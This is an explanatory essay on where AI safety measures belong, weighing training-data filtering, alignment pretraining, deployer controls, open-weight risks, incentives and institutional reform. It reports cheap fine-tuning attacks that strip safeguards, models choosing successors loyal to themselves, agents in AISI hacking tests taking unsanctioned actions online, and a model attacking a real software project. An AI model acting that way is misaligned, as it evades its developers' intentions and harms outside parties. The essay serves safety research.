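Engineers often aim for at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. In tests of AI models, jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, succeed tens of percent of the time. Comparing the two figures requires knowing what happens after a jailbreak, because a 30 percent success rate may be tolerable if the user gets a rude poem, while even one success in a million may be too many if the user gets real help with a weapon.

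### Training in the middle of the map

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, divides the path from a silicon chip to a harm into seven stages. The stages follow the order of production and begin well before training.

| Stage | Example | How they class measures here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip designers and manufacturers | NVIDIA | Upstream |
| 2. Cloud computing providers | Google Cloud | Upstream |
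| 3. Data suppliers | YouTube | Upstream |
| 4. Model developers | Google DeepMind | Downstream |
| 5. Application deployers | Google, with its Gemini chatbot | Downstream |
| 6. Supporting platforms | A social network that carries AI-made posts | Downstream |
| 7. End users | A person asking for medical advice | Not classed |

This classification puts model developers in the downstream half, which would surprise most AI safety researchers. It matters because a common reason for working on training is that few organisations do the training, and that reason applies even more strongly to chips. Curl and Rozenshtein report that NVIDIA has 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chip design and that ASML alone supplies the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading chip factories use. Governments can also count chips, stop people from buying them, and spot large data centres by satellite.

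A developer can alter what a model knows and how it tends to act, while a chipmaker can only affect how much computing somebody gets. The case for training therefore has to depend on this difference as well as on the small number of developers.

### Four premises and their weak points

The argument for placing "upstream" at training has four premises: one AI model is used for many purposes, few organisations train the strongest models, those organisations know the most about them, and a disposition that a model learns in training carries over into its later uses.

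Suppose 1,000 companies build products on a model that tends to reveal customers' private details. If each company builds its own filter for $20,000, they spend $20 million in total. If the developer can train the tendency away for $2 million, that costs a tenth as much and also protects the customers of companies that would never have built a filter. But a fault that the developer misses also reaches all 1,000 companies. McDermid and colleagues worry about common mode failures, in which several parts fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose a company uses one model to check another, and each misses one dangerous answer in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous answer in 10,000 gets past both. If both are versions of the same underlying model and miss the same answers, one in 100 still gets through.

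Dealing with a few developers is easier than dealing with everyone who uses AI. After summits in Britain and Korea, for instance, 16 major developers agreed to publish safety frameworks. But other developers catch up. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) puts the usual gap between the leading models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, at six to twelve months. The gap can be shorter. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint investigation of Chinese models, cites an American developer's finding that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. A safeguard that only the leading companies adopt may therefore give people a few months' protection, which could still be valuable if they use the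 time to repair their software.

A developer can inspect the training data, the weights and the results of every test, while a company that rents the model sees little more than its answers. But the developer doesn't know the setting in which the model will be used. It may know that a driving model does worse on roads unlike those it was trained on. To find out whether a model trained in France would be dangerous in Germany, somebody has to compare the road signs, what they mean, and how far away a car can read them. McDermid and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with an electric motor, which has far fewer possible uses than a language model. One car might have a motor for each wheel and another a single motor on the rear axle, and analysing every possible arrangement was more complicated than analysing one actual car.

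Finally, a company that builds on a model gets the model's habits along with its abilities. If training has taught the model to flatter people, it may flatter both a student using a tutoring app and an investor using a finance app. A good disposition can carry over too. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, so this argument depends on how well the disposition survives that training. Researchers have tested how well both knowledge and behaviour survive.

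### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. They trained one model on all the text. For the others, they removed biology text that might help someone make a weapon. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9 percent in the final stage. The strictest version dropped every flagged document. A milder version used a small AI model to check the flagged documents in the final stage and keep those that seemed harmless, so only about 5 percent of that stage's documents were removed. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

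They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology that stands in for knowledge of biological weapons. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, while random guessing among four answers would score 25. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format that didn't show the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On other subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

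The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over about 10,000 training steps. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training had usually failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models held up better than models with those safeguards in all but one kind of attack. The researchers also tested fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which is likely to happen in practice and can undo safeguards by accident. It soon undid circuit breaking, one of the best existing safeguards, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

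An attack on this scale is still cheap. It took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $136 at $4 an hour per chip. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the main obstacle would be getting the right text, because the harmless stand-in data and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But they don't know how much dangerous text an attacker would need.

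Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing facts. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work, gives the same warning about models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with such a search tool could find the facts without the model, which is true, but a novice might still need the model to explain them.

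These were small models, and a multiple-choice test can't show whether somebody could make a weapon. Later work on filtering gives reasons for both optimism and caution. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. If an article about a town's history contains one paragraph on treating cholera, a document-level filter has to keep or remove the whole article, while a token-level filter can hide just that paragraph.

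Rathi and Radford's models had at most 1.8 billion weights and were too weak for tests of dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. When they filtered out individual tokens, their largest model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to cutting computation about thirtyfold. Both methods worked better as the models grew. If that trend continues, filtering would be more useful on today's largest models, but those are far bigger than any in the study.

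On 26 October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but that the effect did not necessarily last after fine-tuning. The durability that O'Brien and colleagues found may therefore depend on the kind of model.

### Teaching behaviour during pre-training

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because few documents contain them. A tendency such as rudeness doesn't require precise knowledge, and a model could pick it up almost anywhere. Studies that removed toxic text from training data found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour, perhaps because they had learned less about what to avoid.

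Adding good examples may work better. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* on different amounts of writing about AI. They then described difficult situations to each model and asked it to choose between two actions. In one situation, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. They called the second choice misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers intended.

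The ordinary model made the misaligned choice 45 percent of the time. Removing most writing about AI from its training data reduced this to 31 percent. Keeping that writing and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI, equal to about 1 percent of the training data, reduced it to 9 percent. The documents covered situations like those in the questions, which could have made the test too easy, but the rate also fell from 40 percent to 6 percent on separate questions with no matching documents.

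The difference persisted when both models received the same post-training and a prompt asking for good behaviour. The misaligned rate was 34 percent for the ordinary model and 9 percent for the one trained on the added documents. The method reduced average scores on tests of ability by at most four percentage points. Developers could get most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training, so they wouldn't have to restart training.

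But a disposition can change from one stage of training to the next. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised one model's misaligned rate to 51 percent, yet after post-training that model did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. A model that picks the right answer from two options may also act differently when it has tools and a long task to finish.

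Few researchers propose relying on training data alone. *Position* (2026), a paper about limiting what models can do, divides controls into those applied to the data, to the model's weights or internal workings, and to the finished system, such as filters on its answers. It argues that each kind fails in characteristic ways and that developers should combine them.

### Whether safety is a property of an AI model

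In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) challenge the assumption behind much of this work. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say, as ordinary office emails often do, that a project is due today and ask the recipient to look at an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the criminal never has to show the model that writes the email. To stop the model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing ordinary ones too.

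Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Much of what a terrorist would need to ask is general biology, so a model that could never help a terrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. A propagandist could likewise ask a truthful model for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading part later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading social media posts caused 50 times as much vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

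They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites can stop a phishing attack whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveals far more than a single request does. They still want developers to train models to refuse to produce material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

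This argument is convincing for emails, but it depends on the criminal hiding the context. That is harder when a single AI agent writes the email, builds the fake website and collects the passwords, because the agent then has plenty of evidence about what it is doing. A criminal can divide the work between several agents, but that takes effort and skill.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to other failures. In July 2026, AI agents in AISI's hacking tests took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts, according to the incident report that Willison (2026) quotes. In October, AISI reported replaying a scenario in which the AI model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less. Newer Claude models did attack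 less, but their outputs also more often described the scenario as a test. Mythos 5 had the relevant context and attacked anyway, so its disposition seems to have been part of the problem.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to act on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting. Both this claim and Narayanan and Kapoor's title can be right, because Cullen's claim is about where to intervene and their title is about what safety is. The safety of a car journey depends on the driver, the road and the weather, so it isn't a property of the car, but fitting the car with good brakes still makes most journeys safer.

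Older industries divide the work in much this way. Aircraft makers have to show that their designs are safe, and airlines also need their own safety management, because they know their crews, routes and maintenance. In 2011, American bank regulators told banks to check the financial models they use, including those they buy. A hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to see first likewise needs someone who can notice when the system fails those patients and switch it off, which the developer is poorly placed to do. But a hospital can do almost nothing about a model that helps someone start a pandemic. Controls at the developer matter much more where a single failure could kill huge numbers of people, because controls further downstream may come too late.

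### Why earlier measures are blunter

Curl and Rozenshtein turn the point about context into a general rule that measures tend to be blunter the further upstream they are. A restriction on chips can't separate good uses of computing from bad ones, so it slows medical research as well as weapons development. A developer has more context, and the company that runs an application has more still. That company could, for example, ban political advertisements without restricting other political writing. But someone has to watch for violations, and many companies lack the staff or the motive.

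A rough calculation shows when removing an ability from a model is justified. Suppose people make 1,000 requests that depend on the ability, and ten are harmful. Removing it stops all ten, along with the 990 harmless requests. Suppose a company that knows its customers would instead stop eight of the harmful requests and mistakenly refuse 20 harmless ones. Removing the ability then prevents two more harmful uses but also blocks 970 more harmless ones, so it is the better choice only if a harmful use does more than 485 times as much damage as a harmless one does good.

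Writing emails easily fails that test. One phishing email can do a lot of damage, but most do none, and ordinary emails are useful. Detailed help with a biological weapon could pass, since one success might kill millions. A more selective filter also changes the answer. If the developer could stop all ten harmful requests while blocking 50 harmless ones, the blunter measure would block only 30 more harmless uses, and the break-even ratio would fall from 485 to 15. So it matters that Rathi and Radford could remove medicine from a model's abilities with little damage to biology.

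The calculation assumes every request goes through a company that checks it. Curl and Rozenshtein note that upstream measures become more valuable when the people causing harm are anonymous or abroad, because downstream enforcement may never reach them. In the example, if half the harmful users run the model where nobody checks requests, downstream checks stop four harmful requests instead of eight. The break-even ratio for removing the ability completely then falls to about 162.

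### Models that anyone can download

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer can't see their requests or cut off their access. They can also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee says a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model, which the US standards agency NIST called the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

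The committee's report also describes how hard it is to trace such models. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. The model's original training and behaviour carry over into that product. The experiments on filtering suggest why they can persist even though safeguards are easy to remove. Pre-training shapes a model deeply, while refusals that a developer adds afterwards are often shallow. A developer who plans to release a model's weights therefore has a particular reason to act early in training.

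The companies in the investigation chose Chinese models for their price, performance and flexibility, not to avoid safeguards. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model that was part of a larger system could take six months. This is good evidence that models spread widely and are hard to remove, but it doesn't show how often anyone strips out their safeguards.

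Some attackers use open models. The committee cites public reports that an attacker used an open-source hacking tool, powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in a series of attacks on South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. IANS reports that the committees' chairmen want American developers to produce more models that companies can download and adapt. That might reduce dependence on China, but users could remove the safeguards from American models too, unless developers find safeguards that last.

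Even a perfect safeguard on one model may send attackers to another, much as Australians seem to have switched to other drinks when the tax on alcopops rose. The better and easier to use the downloadable models are, the fewer attacks the safeguard will prevent, and it will prevent hardly any if they match the safeguarded model. Email scanners and patched software don't have this problem, because they work whichever model the attacker chose.

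## The case for placing upstream at institutions and incentives

Critics of model-centric safety want to move attention away from training, but not all in the same direction. Some want to move it downstream of training, to the hospital, bank or benefits office that uses the AI model. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about phishing emails points this way. Bloomfield and Rushby, who study dependable software, likewise complain that attention tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they think is backwards.

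Others place "upstream" earlier in the chain of causes, at the competition, laws and investors that lead a company to build an AI model the way it does.

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents can support both criticisms. Boeing told regulators that a subsystem it was adding to the airliner had already performed well in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and after a series of fatal accidents the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. Someone who looks at the context of use will ask whether the subsystem was safe in this aircraft, with these pilots. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) also examines why Boeing suppressed so much of its safety work, and attributes this to business pressure.

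These critics argue that institutions help cause the harm. Most don't make a point of calling institutions "upstream", and their case doesn't depend on the word. People in public health do use it in this sense. Corporations and Health's *Beyond 'AI for Social Good' (AI4SG)* (2021) applies "upstream" and "downstream" to charitable AI projects, and criticizes many of them for treating social problems as a shortage of data. Economists tend to follow the order of production instead, so for them the company that trains the AI model is upstream.

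### Safer parts and the same harm

An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University makes the general case for looking beyond the AI model. It distinguishes hazards from harms. Developers typically start with a hazard, such as a model's ability to write malicious code, work out how it could hurt someone, and then try to reduce it in the part of the system they control. The essay recommends starting instead with a harm, finding everything that contributes to it, and only then choosing where to act.

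The order matters because the parts of a system affect each other. Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 honest claims a year, and an AI model wrongly flags 4 percent of them as fraud. Caseworkers check all 400 flags and catch 90 percent of the mistakes, so 40 people wrongly lose their benefits. The developer then halves the model's error rate, which cuts the wrong flags to 200. But the office now trusts the model more and cuts its staff, and the remaining caseworkers catch only 60 percent of the mistakes. As a result, 80 people wrongly lose their benefits, twice as many as before the model improved.

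If the office had kept its staff, the better model would have cut the number to 20. The example is therefore a reason to watch what the office does, but it doesn't count against improving the model. The essay likewise calls model evaluations necessary but insufficient.

Its own example is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The official response, which concentrated on the levee that broke, led to a $14.5 billion flood control system. But run-down public services and crumbling infrastructure also contributed to the deaths, and a new levee doesn't repair those. This fairly explains the deaths, but it doesn't show that the money would have saved more lives elsewhere. Weak public services do much less damage during a storm if the water never gets into the city, and people who work on AI training hope to build a similar barrier.

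The essay's more recent example is chatbots. Developers often filter individual replies for forbidden content, but some users have very long conversations, which can wear down a model's safety training, and some have reported harm to their mental health. A developer may forbid such use in its terms of service, but car makers can't rely on that defence, because they have to plan for "ordinary abuse" even when a contract prohibits it.

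The essay also addresses which institutions should do this work. It borrows a list of four requirements for good regulation, which are independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to carry things out. AI developers have plenty of expertise about their models and the capacity to change them, but they aren't independent of their own profits and don't represent the people their products affect. A company's routines can also filter out the very information about risk that a regulator wants. The essay therefore recommends that companies deploying AI assess their specific intended uses, with outside experts involved. This would be expensive, and the essay cites an estimate that public bodies might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union.

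### Reliability and safety

The Knight essay draws on Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, who works in the engineering tradition of system safety. Its engineers trace accidents to the whole arrangement of machines, operators, managers and rules. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) accuses AI safety researchers of confusing safety with reliability, which is how consistently a component does what it should.

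Reliability isn't enough for safety, because a face recognition system that never makes a mistake can help a government persecute a minority. Safety doesn't always require reliability either. Weather forecasts for pilots are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden weather changes.

Both examples are sound, but the forecast is harmless only because a pilot has time to react. An AI agent that breaks into a computer network may finish before anyone looks at what it is doing. The less time people have to correct mistakes, the more safety depends on the AI model making few of them.

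Dobbe also shows how a definition can narrow the options people consider. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report defined a system as one or more AI models combined with components such as an interface or content filters, which leaves out the people who use the system. Someone who accepts this definition will think of better filters, but is less likely to think of staff training, working procedures or a ban on some uses.

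Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron, because safety requirements come from particular settings. This seems too strong. A household socket powers devices its maker has never seen, yet it is fairly safe because plugs, fuses and wiring rules limit what can go wrong. He could answer that the fuses and wiring rules are the wider system he has in mind, but then a general-purpose component can be part of a safe system.

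### Pressure on the people who build AI

Kroll and colleagues look further back for causes, inside the organisations that build technology. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals on the Challenger space shuttle could fail in the cold, but NASA still launched it in 1986, and it exploded. The inquiry could identify the part that failed, but a better seal wouldn't have fixed an organisation that went ahead with a launch despite a known danger.

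Their example from AI is a program that American health services used to pick out patients who needed extra care. Its developers had it predict each patient's costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients had less money spent on them than white patients with the same illness, so the program underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but missed this source of it. A program could predict costs perfectly and still have this fault, because the mistake was in choosing to predict costs.

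Kroll and colleagues list several warning signs, including permanent rush, a culture of "no bad news", weak internal controls and short-term financial thinking. They recommend senior jobs for safety staff and rewards for people who habitually look for faults. This advice is sensible, but the evidence comes mostly from investigations of disasters. Kroll and colleagues also say that these warning signs are common in the technology industry. If so, many companies have them but haven't had a disaster, and measuring how much the signs matter would require comparing accident rates at companies with and without them.

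Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made a similar argument in *Science* in 2023. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, they noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a new taskforce on AI models. Lazar and Nelson thought the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit current and future dangers.

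The cuts are a good example of a problem training can't fix, since managers decide which teams a company keeps. But Lazar doesn't want to replace technical work. After a workshop he helped organise, Stanford Ethics in Society reported his view that setting goals for AI requires deep technical work and an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

### Institutions that stop needing people

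*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies even if no AI model fails, nobody misuses one, and no AI seeks power.

They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because the institutions can't run without human work. Wages equal about 60 percent of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70 percent. A company that wants to make money therefore has to hire people and sell things that people want.

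If AI does the work more cheaply, people have less influence as workers and as consumers. A strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers, and people without wages have less to spend. Companies that keep people in charge may lose to companies that don't. Kulveit and colleagues add that when an institution already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.

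Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, including $80 billion from taxes on people's wages and shopping. If it governs so badly that people earn and spend a tenth less, it loses $8 billion. If AI companies paid $90 billion and people paid only $10 billion, the same reaction would cost the government $1 billion, so it would have much less reason to care how people react. In Meadows's terms, a balancing loop that pulled the government back towards its citizens' interests would have become weaker. Meanwhile, a reinforcing loop may grow stronger, as companies that profit from AI use the money to influence the law and then profit more.

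Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. An AI model that faithfully does what a company wants will also help it replace its workers. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they fear.

The argument is a forecast, and institutions might keep serving people whose work they no longer need. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies still spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live in countries that depend on other people's work, and that we have never seen what happens when that dependence disappears. That is true, but for the same reason nobody knows how well votes alone would protect people. Training might also matter, since a model that refused to help rig an election, for example, would protect one of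 the ways people steer their governments.

### AI as a determinant of health

Public health scholars have begun to treat AI, like income or housing, as an influence on the health of whole populations. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) borrow the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is a person's own use of AI, such as asking a chatbot about a rash. Ambient exposure is the AI that affects people whether or not they use it. For example, an insurer may use AI to judge a person's claim, or a hospital may use it to decide how long they wait.

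Parikh and colleagues suggest regulation for ambient exposure and education for personal exposure. They recognise that the division isn't neat, comparing AI use to drinking, which depends on both taste and taxes. *AI & Public Health*, from the association of public health schools ASPPH, reports that 72 percent of American teenagers aged 13 to 17 have used AI companions. Lessons about sensible use may help them, but so might a rule about how companies design the companions.

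Parikh and colleagues use "upstream" for causes such as income, and they place AI partway along the chain from those causes to health. A higher income buys better AI tools, which may give better health information and lead to better decisions. In their survey of 1,163 American adults, 73 percent of those who hadn't finished high school rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree. If AI advice helps people, it could widen the health gap between these groups, as new medical discoveries often have. If the advice is bad, the gap could shrink. Parikh and colleagues say there is no direct evidence yet that AI plays this role.

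Others emphasise how AI gets built into institutions or business. Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, calls AI a "structural determinant of health", because programs that decide who gets a loan also affect who owns a home. Bavli, Lexchin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a new commercial determinant of health*, apply to AI a term that normally covers how business affects health. This puts AI companies in the same category as McKinlay's "manufacturers of illness". AI can be an upstream cause of illness and still have causes of its own, including how companies make money from it, so none of these labels settles where to act.

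### One provider and several competing firms

Schmit also writes that competition rewards reckless AI development. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses an economic model to work out when companies would invest in safety without regulation, and finds that competition can sometimes help.

In Tsoy's economic model, one provider trains a language model and several competing firms build products on it. His example is travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training. They act in this order:

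1. The provider decides how much safety work to do.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using its AI model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety work to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Everyone tries to maximise profit and can predict what the others will do next, so Tsoy solves the last step first and works backwards. The provider's work benefits every agency, but it is less well suited to any one agency's customers than the agency's own work. The economic model expresses this as:

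safety of a chatbot = agency's own work + (provider's work)^ρ

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The lower it is, the less of the provider's work carries over.

A simplified example with invented figures shows why the provider may do too little. There are eight agencies, ρ is ½ (so the provider's work counts as its square root), and each unit of safety work costs $10,000. Each agency wants a safety level of 10, because beyond that another unit would cost more than it saves in accidents. The provider negotiates well enough to collect half of what its safety work saves the agencies.

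If the provider buys 4 units, each agency gets a benefit of 2 and has to buy only 8 units itself. The eight agencies save $160,000 between them. The provider collects $80,000 of that in fees and has spent $40,000, so it gains $40,000. If it buys 16 units, the agencies save $320,000. The provider collects $160,000, which is what it spent, so it gains nothing. It therefore buys 4 units, although the nine companies together would gain $160,000 from 16 units and only $120,000 from 4.

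The agencies could afford to pay the provider for doing more. But they negotiate separately, after the provider has spent the money, so the deal doesn't happen.

The effect of a minimum standard depends on its level and on whom it applies to.

| Rule | Provider's units | Each agency's units | Safety of each chatbot | Total units bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 10 | 68 |
| Chatbots must reach 9 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 68 |
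| Chatbots must reach 12 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 84 |
| Provider must buy 16 | 16 | 6 | 10 | 64 |

A standard for the agencies changes nothing if it is below the level they already choose. A higher one makes the chatbots safer but costs the agencies more, and if it is too strict they may stop using AI. The standard for the provider unexpectedly saves the industry money but leaves the chatbots no safer, because each agency cuts its own work by the amount it gains. To make the chatbots safer in this example, the rule would have to require more than 100 units from the provider.

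This changes when there are many more firms. The provider then earns so much from its safety work that it may do all of it, and the firms add nothing. If the provider still does less than would be best for the industry, no one makes up the difference, and the products are less safe.

Competition generally pushes the agencies to do more safety work than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. But competition also leaves each agency with less profit to protect, and so less reason to invest in safety. Tsoy therefore finds that more competition can raise or lower safety.

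He also finds that if a government moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, nobody's safety work changes, because the provider charges higher fees. Adding new liability does increase safety work, as long as more work would prevent most of the accidents. If most would happen anyway, the extra cost can reduce safety work by making AI less profitable for everyone.

The main limitation is that the agencies count only accidents that have negative consequences for them. If a chatbot hurts someone who never complains or sues, the harm doesn't affect the safety level the agency aims for. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, and assumes that regulators enforce rules perfectly and that more safety work never makes an AI model less useful. He notes that weak regulation could reduce safety in an earlier economic model by Laufer and colleagues, but not in his. Anyone using either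 result has to check which assumptions fit the industry.

### AI measures on Meadows's list

Meadows's list can accommodate most of the measures that critics of model-centric safety propose.

| Measure | Place on the list | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| A higher test score that AI models must reach before release | Numbers (12) | The setting of a check that already exists |
| Liability for harm | Balancing loops (8) | Companies pay more when their products do more damage |
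| Slowing development | Reinforcing loops (7) | Each advance does less to speed up the next |
| Public reporting of incidents | Information (6) | Other developers, customers and regulators learn what went wrong |
| A law requiring outside audits | Rules (5) | What a company must do to stay in business |
| Seats for the public on standards bodies | Rules (5) or higher | Who writes the rules |

The last row reflects a complaint, repeated by Dobbe, that people from the technology industry dominate the bodies that write Europe's AI standards. Meadows thought that power over the rules mattered more than any single rule. By her reasoning, who sits on a committee can matter more than which test score it chooses. But outsiders need time and technical knowledge to have any influence, and companies can pay for far more of both.

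Real policies often combine several places on the list. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

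An internal safety team is a balancing loop if it can stop a release, and otherwise has little effect. Auditors create a flow of information, whose value depends on who sees their findings and on whether an auditor can criticise the company that hired it without losing the work. If all six companies already meet the minimum standards, the standards will change nothing, like the rule in the travel agency example that chatbots must reach 9. Because the accord is voluntary, it is weaker in Meadows's scheme than a law with the same content.

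On Meadows's list, slowing development ranks one place above balancing loops such as liability, for the reason she gave about cars and brakes. Suppose AI capabilities, on some measure, double every six months, and a government needs two years to write a rule. Capabilities will have grown sixteenfold by the time the rule is written, compared with fourfold if they double once a year. The slowdown helps only if the government uses the time to write the rule, since slower development without one only postpones the problem.

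A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Slowing down together could avoid this, but competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because such agreements usually hurt customers. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

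The allegation may fail in court, but the worry behind it is reasonable, because companies could use a safety pact to keep prices high. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. The suit also illustrates why Meadows ranked rules above the speed of growth, since a rule that lawmakers wrote for other industries may decide whether companies can slow down together. A government could avoid the problem by imposing the same limit on every company, so they wouldn't need an agreement.

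### Where the system ends

All of these rankings assume that the system is the AI industry, and they change if the system is a single AI model. Training then ranks high, because it gives the model whatever goals it has, and goals are third on Meadows's list. A filter that blocks certain replies ranks much lower, and liability law is outside the system. If the system is the industry, raising the pass mark for all models on a safety test from 90 to 95 percent only changes a number, which is the weakest kind of change. If the system is all of society, as it is for Kulveit and colleagues, even a new liability law for AI developers is a fairly small adjustment to one industry.

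A researcher who calls training a deep intervention and a sociologist who calls the same training a shallow one can both be right, because they are ranking it within different systems. Each can also rank their own work higher by choosing a convenient boundary for the system.

To choose the boundary less arbitrarily, Kroll and colleagues recommend first defining the loss to be prevented, then including as much of the system's development, operation and management as is needed to trace how that loss could occur. If the loss is people wrongly losing their benefits, the system has to include the office, its staffing and the right to appeal. If the loss is an AI agent attacking a real software project during a test, the system includes the agent's training, the safeguards around the test and whoever decided to give the agent internet access.

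This rule won't always produce one answer, because people can disagree about which causes are worth tracing, but it rules out the narrowest boundary in both examples. It also allows a fairer comparison than Meadows's ranks do, because the number of people who keep their benefits per $100,000 spent, whether on training the model or on hiring caseworkers, doesn't depend on where anyone draws the boundary.

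### Slow laws and missing methods

The most common reply to critics who want to change institutions is that institutions change too slowly. Schmit, who is sympathetic to these critics, calls this the "pacing problem". A law has to define what it regulates, and a precise definition of AI may be out of date soon after the law passes. Schmit therefore prefers to begin with "soft law", meaning standards that are often voluntary and can be revised quickly. One review found more than 600 sets of such standards for AI. They are hard to enforce, so Schmit proposes letting companies satisfy a law by following an approved standard, much as American regulators rely on a private body's accreditation of hospitals. That would be faster, but it would also give more power to whoever writes the standards, which worries Dobbe.

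The White House accord suggests that institutions can sometimes move quickly. The deadline for hiring auditors is only three months after its signing. But a company can change its training even faster, and without persuading anyone outside the company.

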